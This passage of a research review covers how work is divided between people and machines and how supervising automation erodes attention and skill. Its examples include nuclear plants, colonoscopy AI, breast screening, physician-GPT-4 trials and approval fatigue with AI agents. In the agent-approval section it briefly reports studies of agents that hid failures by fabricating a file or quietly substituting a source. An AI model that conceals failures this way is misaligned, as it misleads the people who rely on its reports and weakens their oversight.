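Surgeons can also provide demonstrations without operating a robot. The rabbit experiment trained its robot on 849 demonstrations from live operations, in which surgeons used hand-held instruments fitted with a logging device. According to *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, about three quarters of minimally invasive abdominal operations in an American sample from 2012 to 2019 used hand-held instruments rather than a robot, and normally only the video from such operations is kept. If hospitals adopted the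 logging device, surgeons could train robots without ever using one. The surgeon who chose each phase of the rabbits' operations was filling in for a model that had failed. A record of those choices could be used to train a replacement model.

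## Under what conditions can roles be fixed in advance?

The surgeon's role in the rabbit experiment may last only until someone trains a better model. By contrast, factories have kept welding robots behind fences for more than fifty years, and that division of labor still works.

In *Function allocation myths, process, and emerging methods*, a review from Idaho National Laboratory, the first step in designing a system is to determine whether complete automation is mandatory, for example for safety, and whether it is achievable. Unless it is both, the designer has to divide the work between people and machines. The cases from medicine, war and robotics, with a few from nuclear power and games, suggest six conditions under which the designer can fix this division before the system is used.

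| Condition | A case that meets it | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| The task and setting are bounded | IDx-DR, which looks for one eye disease | Waymo's cars at freeway roadworks |
| The difference in ability is large, known and stable | Arithmetic | Chess played by a person and a computer as a team |
| The parts of the work depend little on each other | A welding robot behind a fence | A hybrid insulin pump at mealtimes |
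| The person has time to act | A nuclear plant that follows British guidance | The Salem Unit 2 reactor after a 1996 change |
| The person can judge the output without relying on the machine | A radiologist using early computer-aided detection (CAD) | The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado |
| The same party holds authority and liability | IDx-DR, whose maker answers for its readings | A weapon that chooses its own targets |

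### Why each condition matters

A designer can test a machine only in situations that somebody has thought to list. IDx-DR's narrow use kept that list short. Freeway driving is less bounded than it seems, because road crews sometimes close part of the road. The incidents behind California's freeway ban on Waymo included one on 5 November 2026, when three cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The state's motor vehicle department found that such incursions kept happening and called them "an imminent hazard to public safety", as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The cars were allowed on freeways at the time, but the closure had changed what driving there required.

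The boundary has to cover both the task and the setting. In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, the special rapporteur Christof Heyns thought that an autonomous weapon might comply with the laws of war if it only returned fire on a traditional battlefield. He could not assume the same if it had to distinguish a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes.

If the difference in ability between person and machine is small, the right choice may depend on which person is on duty. If nobody has measured the difference, the designer is guessing. If it is changing, the assignment will go out of date. Fitts and colleagues assigned computation to machines in 1951, and that assignment still holds because people have only fallen further behind. In chess, the right assignment has probably changed. After IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997, the world champion Garry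 Kasparov argued that a person working with a computer would still beat a computer alone. *What Will Remain for People to Do* (2025), by the economist Daniel Susskind, describes how DeepMind's AlphaZero trained against itself for a day in 2017, then played a hundred games against the best existing program without losing one. Susskind doubts that a human partner now adds anything. A rule that gave the person the final choice of move might have been sensible in 2000, but it would probably be a handicap today.

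Dividing a task also creates work, because the person and machine have to coordinate. *Requirements for effective function allocation* therefore asks whether each can manage all its duties at once, including coordination, as well as each duty separately. Handovers add work too, so *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) regards switching a task back and forth between person and machine as a problematic long-term strategy. A worker outside a robot's fence needs little coordination with it beyond knowing whether the weld is finished, while a hybrid insulin pump has to make up for any mistake the patient makes at a meal.

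In *Early initiation of safety systems*, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation says it wants safety systems to keep a plant within safe limits for about 30 minutes without relying on any action by the operators. The operators can use that time to work out what has happened.

At Salem Unit 2, an American reactor, the operators had much less time. If the reactor leaked coolant, emergency pumps would draw water from a storage tank, and the crew would later have to switch them to recirculating water. The approved method combined automatic valve movements with more than ten manual steps. In March 1996 the plant changed the procedure, assuming that the crew would have 11.3 minutes for the switch after a small leak. In *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) objected that the plant lacked adequate evidence for the worst case, in which one of the automatic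 valves failed to close. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, so no crew had practised it there.

The NRC's reviewers consider how fast people react, the route an operator has to walk, the conditions along the way, and the time needed to recover from a mistake. A designer who allows time only for the decision will overestimate how much a person can do.

Someone who checks a machine also needs information from another source, or the check may repeat the machine's mistake. Radiologists using early CAD read the mammogram themselves before the software marked it. The Patriot crew had little beyond the computer's classification and an unanswered identification query. The NRC considered this need when a plant modified its post-accident sampling equipment in a way that gave operators more steps. It accepted the change partly because other sampling methods would still be available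 if the equipment malfunctioned.

Liability gives people a reason to take care, but only the party with authority can act on that reason. The maker of IDx-DR decides how the system reads an image and accepts liability for the reading. For an autonomous weapon, Heyns's report to the UN Human Rights Council lists programmers, manufacturers, commanders, the soldiers who deploy it and political leaders as candidates for responsibility, but it is hard to hold any of them responsible. A commander, for example, is traditionally responsible for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known it was coming, and they may not understand the weapon's programming well enough for that. One remedy Heyns considered was to require states to assign responsibility before they use the weapon.

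Giving the person final authority does not always solve this problem. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that the principle "the human must have final authority over the automation" is right only in some contexts, because people have limited abilities and authority is tied to responsibility. A driver who gets a fifth of a second's warning has too little time to use their authority over the brakes, and it would be unfair to hold them liable as if they had been in control.

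### Which conditions can a system do without?

IDx-DR meets five of the six conditions. It fails on independent judgment, because a family doctor usually can't read a retinal image. The arrangement works anyway because nobody asks the doctor to check the reading. Time and independent judgment are essential only where the person's job is to check the machine or take over from it. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode leaves a sailor about five seconds, which is acceptable only if the main human decision is the earlier one to switch that mode on.

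Early CAD shows that a clear division of work can meet most of the conditions and still be a poor one. The task was narrow, and the radiologist had time, could judge the image, made the decision and was mainly liable for it. But the software was not clearly better than the radiologists, and it did not improve their accuracy in the largest studies of everyday practice.

Losing the boundary is probably the most damaging failure, because other conditions depend on it. Once the Army used Patriot's automatic protocol outside the heavy missile attacks it was designed for, earlier knowledge of the classifier's reliability was little help in predicting its performance. As a result, no one knew how the crew's ability compared with the computer's anymore.

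These lessons come from individual cases, and investigators are more likely to study accidents than systems that run without incident. Some fixed roles may work well for years in loosely bounded settings without anyone writing about them. The six conditions are therefore better used as a checklist than to predict failure.

### Can a designer know enough?

In *The Future of Function Allocation* (1996), the psychologists Peter Hancock and Stephen Scallen doubted that designers could ever satisfy such a list completely. They were responding to Robert Fuld, who had argued from his own experience that formal function allocation was a frustrating way to design anything. They called the problem "chronically underspecified", arguing that no one at any point in the design process knows enough about the situation to describe every task in the terms of the Fitts list and assign it to a human or a machine.

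Uber's test car in Tempe illustrates their objection. Its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The designers could have added that case, but they would probably still have missed another.

One response is to let the roles change during operation. Someone then has to decide what triggers a change, which the 1996 article left open, according to a comment in Hancock and Scallen's *Triggering Dynamic Function Allocation* (1997). The objection also has limits. In a 1997 debate recorded in *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done* (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998), Hancock spoke against the motion that nobody can ever allocate functions rationally. Debaters don't always believe their side, but the two positions are consistent, because a designer can have good reasons for each assignment and still leave some situations out.

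De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list by arguing that a theory doesn't need to cover every case to be useful, and that most decisions to automate follow the simple rule that machines take over whatever they do better than people. They find this pattern in aviation, robotics and driving, where machines have mostly taken over routine work and people have kept diagnosis and planning. More detailed models tend to apply to fewer cases. One model they discuss estimated a driver's workload from age, speed and the curve of the road to decide when to show messages. Its estimates were precise, but De Winter and Dodou doubt that it would work outside a laboratory.

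Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. The rule may correctly predict that airlines will automate level flight, but a designer can't use it to decide what the autopilot should do when two speed sensors disagree. Hancock and Scallen are concerned with the second kind of problem, and a designer who has to fix roles in advance will meet many of them. Fitts himself came to think less of his list, calling the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962.

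Fitts also noticed a difficulty that strengthens their objection. If psychologists understood exactly how a person performs a function, engineers could presumably build a machine to do it as well or better. So a designer who specifies a task completely has gone a long way towards automating it. The tasks left to people tend to be the ones nobody could describe well, and those are the hardest to assign in advance.

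### Competence and entitlement

So far, the main reason for giving a task to a person has been competence, meaning that the person does it better. Another reason is entitlement, meaning that the person ought to do it regardless of who does it better. The competence argument depends on what machines can do, so if software overtakes radiologists at reading mammograms, that argument for having radiologists read them no longer holds. The American commitment to human involvement in nuclear decisions rests largely on entitlement, which doesn't depend on what machines can do.

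Heyns used both arguments against autonomous weapons. The laws of war forbid attacks that would do disproportionate harm to civilians, and lawyers apply that rule through ideas such as "common sense" and "good faith". Heyns questioned whether programmers could translate these ideas into code, a doubt about competence that better technology might remove. But in his report to the UN Human Rights Council, he also asked whether it is inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, even if machines would save lives on average. If it is, he argued, nothing can justify using such weapons, "no matter the level of technical competence".

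In practice the two arguments are easy to confuse. Some people want a human judge because a human can explain the verdict. Susskind points out that this argument depends on results, even though it sounds like a principle, because a machine may one day give clearer explanations. A doctor pressed to explain a diagnosis often appeals to intuition. In Susskind's view, a moral argument that depends even partly on results will fail once machines perform well enough. Only an argument that ignores results altogether avoids this, and it may become harder to defend as machines improve.

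The economic argument also depends on cost, which can keep a task with a person even after a machine has become better at it. Susskind notes that robots can fold laundry more productively than people, but a human cleaner is so much cheaper that few would buy the robot. Unlike entitlement, this reason weakens as machines get cheaper.

Surveys suggest that the public makes a similar distinction. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a study in which Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults about a sample drawn from 940 occupations. People rated each job twice, first with AI as it was and then with AI that did the job better and more cheaply. The share of occupations they were willing to automate rose from 30% to 58%. Better performance made no difference for a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers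 and therapists. The second rating was about hypothetical AI, and people may feel differently about a real system.

Objections of this kind can be specific. In a survey of nine countries, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) found that opposition to lethal autonomy was connected with concern about one use, fully autonomous lethal force, and did not predict people's attitudes to military AI in general. Entitlement may therefore give a designer a reason to reserve one decision for a person, but not to keep machines out of the rest of the work.

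The legal scholar Aziz Huq examined several justifications for a right to a human decision by government and found all of them inadequate, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024). He would replace it with a right to a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it, so the question is again which of them is more competent. This is persuasive for calculating benefits, where applicants mostly want the right amount, but less so for criminal sentencing. Susskind quotes the philosopher John Tasioulas, who sees a form of solidarity in one person judging another, because both are capable of reasoning. A machine's sentence would lack that solidarity even if it were more accurate.

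A human role based on entitlement can be fixed in advance without a stable difference in ability between human and machine, but the person in that role still needs time and independent information, which a legal right may not guarantee. European data-protection law gives people a right to "obtain human intervention" in certain automated decisions. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* notes that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of this review.

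## What happens to a person whose job is to supervise a capable machine?

A supervisor with enough time and independent information can still miss a machine's mistakes. People find it hard to keep watching something that rarely goes wrong, and they lose practice at the work the machine has taken over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

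### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, where automatic controllers keep the process steady and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. Her argument has five steps:

1. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate everything they can. The operator gets the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, including taking over when the automatic system fails.
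2. Taking over requires skill at the controls, which fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. After a long time spent only monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one.
3. The operator also has to work out what has gone wrong. People learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and they find this knowledge harder to recall if they rarely use it.
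4. Even a knowledgeable operator needs to know the current state of the process. Operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone answering an alarm has to act without that preparation.
5. By the time the operator takes over, the process is usually already in trouble. The operator therefore needs more skill than usual, but has less.

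Monitoring is difficult too. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore use alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Plants traditionally made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

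She thought that checking a computer's decisions was harder still. A computer can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so the person can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it isn't clear how the person should judge the results either.

In 1983, many of the people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge noted a concern that these plants were relying on skills the next generation of operators would not have. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

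### Losing track of the process

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what it means. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied how automation affects it. People did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, and then the program failed. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had been passively taking in the program's answers instead of working things out themselves. If so, a supervisor may lose awareness even with all the relevant information on screen.

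Automation can also hide a developing fault. Suppose a tank springs a leak, and a controller keeps the level constant by opening the inlet valve a little further every minute. The level looks normal until the valve is fully open, and then it drops. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Some versions of the Fitts list count gradual decline under strain as a human strength, but in a machine it makes the failure harder to spot.

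The effect of automation also depends on how people use the attention it frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found that drivers who turned to other tasks were less aware of their surroundings than people driving manually. Highly automated cars give drivers more opportunity to do other things, such as watching television, as the operator in Tempe was.

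Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* describes an "automation conundrum": the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and be able to take over. Suppose someone reviews 200 of a machine's actions a day. If the machine gets one action in 100 wrong, the reviewer should find about two mistakes a day and has a reason to keep looking. If it gets one in 10,000 wrong, there is a mistake only about once every 50 working days, so the reviewer gets almost no practice at finding them.

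### Better routine work, worse recovery

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments tested whether more automation makes failures harder to handle. It ranked versions of each system by degree of automation. A version ranked higher if the machine did more of the work at a given stage, or also took on a later stage in the sequence that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had described: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting.

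A higher degree of automation was associated with better performance while the machine was working (an average correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1). It was also associated with poorer situation awareness (−0.29) and with worse performance after the machine failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall farther. The harm seemed most likely once the machine went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. In air traffic control, that boundary lies between warning that two aircraft will pass too close and recommending a new heading.

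The main challenge came from Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They thought the evidence was weak for complex work, so they had expert operators do realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator, and the trade-off did not appear. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study did not measure routine performance and may have had too little statistical power. They also argued that the operators' own ratings supported the effect. In a separate exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that the field should move from constrained, artificial situations toward the problems that designers of real systems face.

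Both sides could be right. Nuclear operators rehearse failures regularly, so they are among the people most likely to cope when automation stops working. Most people who supervise an AI agent have had no such training, so the laboratory results may better predict how they would do.

### Following the machine when it is wrong

A machine can also keep running and give a wrong answer, in which case the danger is automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the standard scale. Each image came with a rating supposedly from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the ratings and made 12 of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced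 did better, at 82% and 46%, but they still gave a wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

Reviewing studies from several specialties, Heudel, in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, cites a 12% rise in unnecessary recalls when radiologists received wrong AI prompts.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn studied military decisions in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task, with advice from either a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore make some supervisors worse by giving them confidence in a system before they know how it fails. The participants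 were members of the public, so trained officers may behave differently.

### Do doctors lose their skills?

Unlike automation bias, which affects decisions made with the machine's help, deskilling affects what people can do without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen.

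Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months afterwards. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

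On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%. A trial that compared only days with and without AI would have shown a gain of about three points from AI, even though doctors using it found no more than they had before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit reported in earlier randomised trials may have come from doctors performing worse when they worked without AI.

The study has serious limits. It did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, and the patients in the two periods differed somewhat. Colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), thought this extra work might explain the decline. The drop was largest at the centres that had started with the highest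 rates, so part of it could be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy, which matter more, hardly changed.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect the doctors became less motivated and focused when the AI was off. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved around the image less when AI was marking it. If attention was the problem, it might recover once the AI was gone.

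A Norwegian trial supports this. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
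| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI, which was the only statistically significant change. Afterwards, neither group was significantly worse or had clearly learned anything from it. Six doctors got worse between the first and last phases, five got better and two stayed the same. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any deskilling may be temporary. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small effect.

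A Japanese hospital put AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms and followed the results for three years. According to *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. However, doctors may have improved with ordinary practice over the three years, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

The Polish result is therefore a warning, and later studies have not confirmed it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in that study. There is evidence of lasting skill loss in accounting. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes accountants who had used an automated system that did not involve AI for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

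People who start out with AI may never acquire the skill. Natali (2025) calls this "upskilling inhibition" and distinguishes it from the loss of an existing skill. In an Anthropic experiment, also reported by Scientific American, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz about what they had learned, the engineers with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill they would need to supervise an AI programmer.

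### Approving the work of an AI agent

A plant operator monitors a process whose normal behaviour is at least familiar, but an AI agent may do something different each time, and its user has to approve steps in a plan they didn't write. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that this role wears down the abilities it requires.

They attribute approval fatigue partly to the work each prompt requires. To approve a step properly, the user has to judge whether it is correct and safe and what it might lead to, while remembering the agent's plan and what it has already done. The evidence is spread across long records of the agent's reasoning, tool use and exchanges with other programs, which pile up faster than anyone can read them.

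Users respond by taking shortcuts. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both assumptions save time and are often right. But other studies have found agents that hid a failure, for example by fabricating a file or substituting another source for one they couldn't reach. A user who reads only the agent's summary is unlikely to notice.

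Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to form good habits. The second objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They answer that people rarely read explanations closely and that a wrong explanation can make a wrong action more convincing. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They doubt that training on human ratings can achieve this, because tired users may give high ratings to work they haven't checked.

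The reply about search engines is convincing, but the evidence for lasting damage is weaker than the slogan implies. Much of it comes from other kinds of automation, users' own reports and studies of chatbots. One study found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but we can infer little from that about whether they could supervise an agent. The Norwegian trial also suggests that some losses are reversible. Approval fatigue, however, doesn't depend on loss of skill, because someone who could easily spot a dangerous command will still miss it if they have stopped reading what they approve.

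### Which remedies work?

The best-tested remedies make people think before they accept a machine's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared several designs in an experiment with 199 people. Some participants had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance more than adding explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason to remove them.

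Making a judgment before seeing the machine's answer does not guarantee a better result. Radiologists using early computer-aided detection (CAD) read each mammogram before they saw the software's marks, and the largest studies still found no improvement in accuracy. An independent first judgment gives the person something to compare with the machine's answer, but when the two differ, they still have to work out which is wrong.

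Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotation, in which people move between tasks or alternate between working with and without AI. The Polish centres in effect alternated by switching the AI on and off by day, and detection fell there. The Japanese hospital had AI in only half its rooms, and detection did not fall. Neither study compared rotation with constant use of AI, so nobody knows whether the Polish doctors would have done even worse without the AI-free days.

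Bainbridge suggested that operators practice by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than set responses. In the last phase of the Norwegian trial, doctors who went back to working without AI did about as well as before. This is encouraging, but the trial had no comparison group that kept using AI. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

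Seeded errors are mistakes that an organisation plants in a machine's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. For the reviewer who checks 200 actions a day and meets a real mistake every 50 days, one planted mistake a day would give them regular practice and show whether they were still paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break or retraining, but they report no trial of this with AI agents. Bainbridge, however, warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. In one study she cited, people made the decisions themselves anyway, and having to check the computer as well made the overall results worse. Telling reviewers straight away which errors were planted might reduce this problem, though that would need testing too.

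Showing people what the automation is doing has had mixed results. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that it helped when the automation controlled individual components, but they could not reproduce the benefit in a further experiment where the automation carried out whole procedures. They advise caution about extending the principle to automation that acts as an agent, which includes AI agents.

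None of these remedies helps much when a failure develops within seconds. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response for such cases, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

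## Do people and AI together do better than either alone?

An imperfect human reviewer could improve the results by catching some of a machine's mistakes, but may also make them worse by overruling the machine when it is right. Researchers have compared these two effects most often in medicine.

### Two comparisons

Suppose a doctor diagnoses 80 of 100 cases correctly, a program gets 90 right, and the doctor using the program gets 85. The program has helped the doctor, but it would have done better by itself. Researchers call an improvement over the person alone "augmentation". Complementarity, also called synergy, is harder to achieve because the pair has to do better than either one alone.

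In the same example, complementarity is possible if the doctor and the program make different mistakes. The doctor gets 20 cases wrong and the program gets 10 wrong. If only four of those cases overlap, at least one of them is right in the other 96, so together they could get 96 right. They agree on the correct answer in 74 cases and disagree in 22, with the program right in 16 of those and the doctor in six. To beat the program, the doctor has to pick the right side in more than 16 of the 22 disagreements. A doctor who had no idea when to trust the program and tossed a coin would pick correctly in 11 of them on average, for a total of 85, which is better than the doctor's 80 alone but worse than the program's 90.

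Where the law or an ethical principle requires a person to decide, the machine alone isn't an option, so the relevant comparison is augmentation, meaning whether a person does better with the machine than without it. Otherwise, an experiment has to measure the person alone, the machine alone and the two together, and many leave out the machine alone.

### What the pooled experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone, and the two together. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, the researchers used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

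On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.64. But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by an effect size of 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the machine was better alone. When the person was better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the machine was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One of the pooled studies shows this pattern using the same interface on different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's own 73%.

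Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on their own answer. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision. Someone who mostly keeps their own answer will stay close to their own level of accuracy, which is an advantage only if they are more accurate than the AI.

Results varied with the type of task. Combinations lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose from a set of options and gained 0.19 on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, though that gain could have been chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no clear difference. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the machine in advance, too few to show whether this is better.

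Most of these experiments predate the wide use of generative AI, so they now serve mainly as a baseline. The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find new studies, extract the numbers and update the analysis. By October 2026, it had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). In these results, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35.

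The pattern has therefore held despite a change of technology. But the second figure is based on only 171 results, because few of the studies tested AI alone. The researchers checked the agents' work on samples of 30 papers at each stage. They also included only peer-reviewed experiments, which often appear a year or more after the models they tested.

The newer analysis found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over the person alone, which the 2024 analysis did not find. Neither finding establishes a cause, because experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways.

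### Doctors with an AI adviser

Two early medical experiments found that access to a more accurate machine did little to help doctors. In the first, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026, first released in 2023), 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays of past patients. They saw each X-ray alone, with an AI's estimated probabilities of disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

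The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its estimates did not improve their average performance. Their readings got better when the AI was very confident and worse when it was uncertain. Showing them the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their readings.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight, the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the AI's estimate and their own as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition, and a faint shadow makes a radiologist 60% sure that this patient has it. The AI's estimate is also 60%. Combining the two as independent findings would give a probability of about 95%, but if both are responses to the same shadow, it should stay close to 60%.

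The researchers calculated that, because of these mistakes, most cases are best given to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone. If radiologists combined the information correctly, far more cases would go to a radiologist with AI help. However, the researchers measured agreement with experts, and most of these chest conditions have no definitive test to show whether the experts were right.

In the second experiment, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American physicians to use either their usual reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the whole chain of reasoning, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

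The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily have been chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers had carefully developed its prompt, whereas the physicians received no training in using the chatbot. Clinicians had also selected and summarised the facts in each case, so the test left out diagnosing a patient by talking to and examining them.

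*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same cases and scoring as the earlier trial to test whether a better workflow would help. In it, 70 physicians used a version of GPT-4 set up to generate its own assessment, compare it with the physician's and list where the two agreed and disagreed. Scores were 85% when physicians saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they answered first and then consulted it, and 75% with conventional sources.

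The workflow therefore produced the improvement that plain access to a chatbot had not. But the AI alone scored 87% in the main results (the abstract gives 90%), which was not significantly different from either group. The trial showed augmentation, since physicians did better with the AI than without it, but they only roughly matched the AI alone. The 75% baseline came from the first answers of the physicians who consulted the AI second, not from a separate control group, and the AI-alone score came from just 30 responses.

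The AI's second opinion was also less independent than it looked. The researchers had told it to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the physician's answer influenced it anyway. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that this influence can make the AI's recommendations better or worse. If the AI picks up the physician's mistake, their agreement is not much evidence that they are right.

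Newer work suggests that language models can both help and mislead physicians (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*).

The evidence that people and AI do better together is stronger when nobody has to decide which to believe. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because people and AI systems tended to make different mistakes. The analysis doesn't show that a busy doctor with a chatbot would get the same benefit, since the doctor has to resolve each disagreement personally.

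### Breast screening

The largest trials with real patients are in breast screening. European programmes commonly have two radiologists read each mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard method or to screening with AI. The AI gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI also marking suspicious areas.

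*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and had 44% fewer readings to do. But a screening programme can raise its detection rate by finding cancers that would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years.

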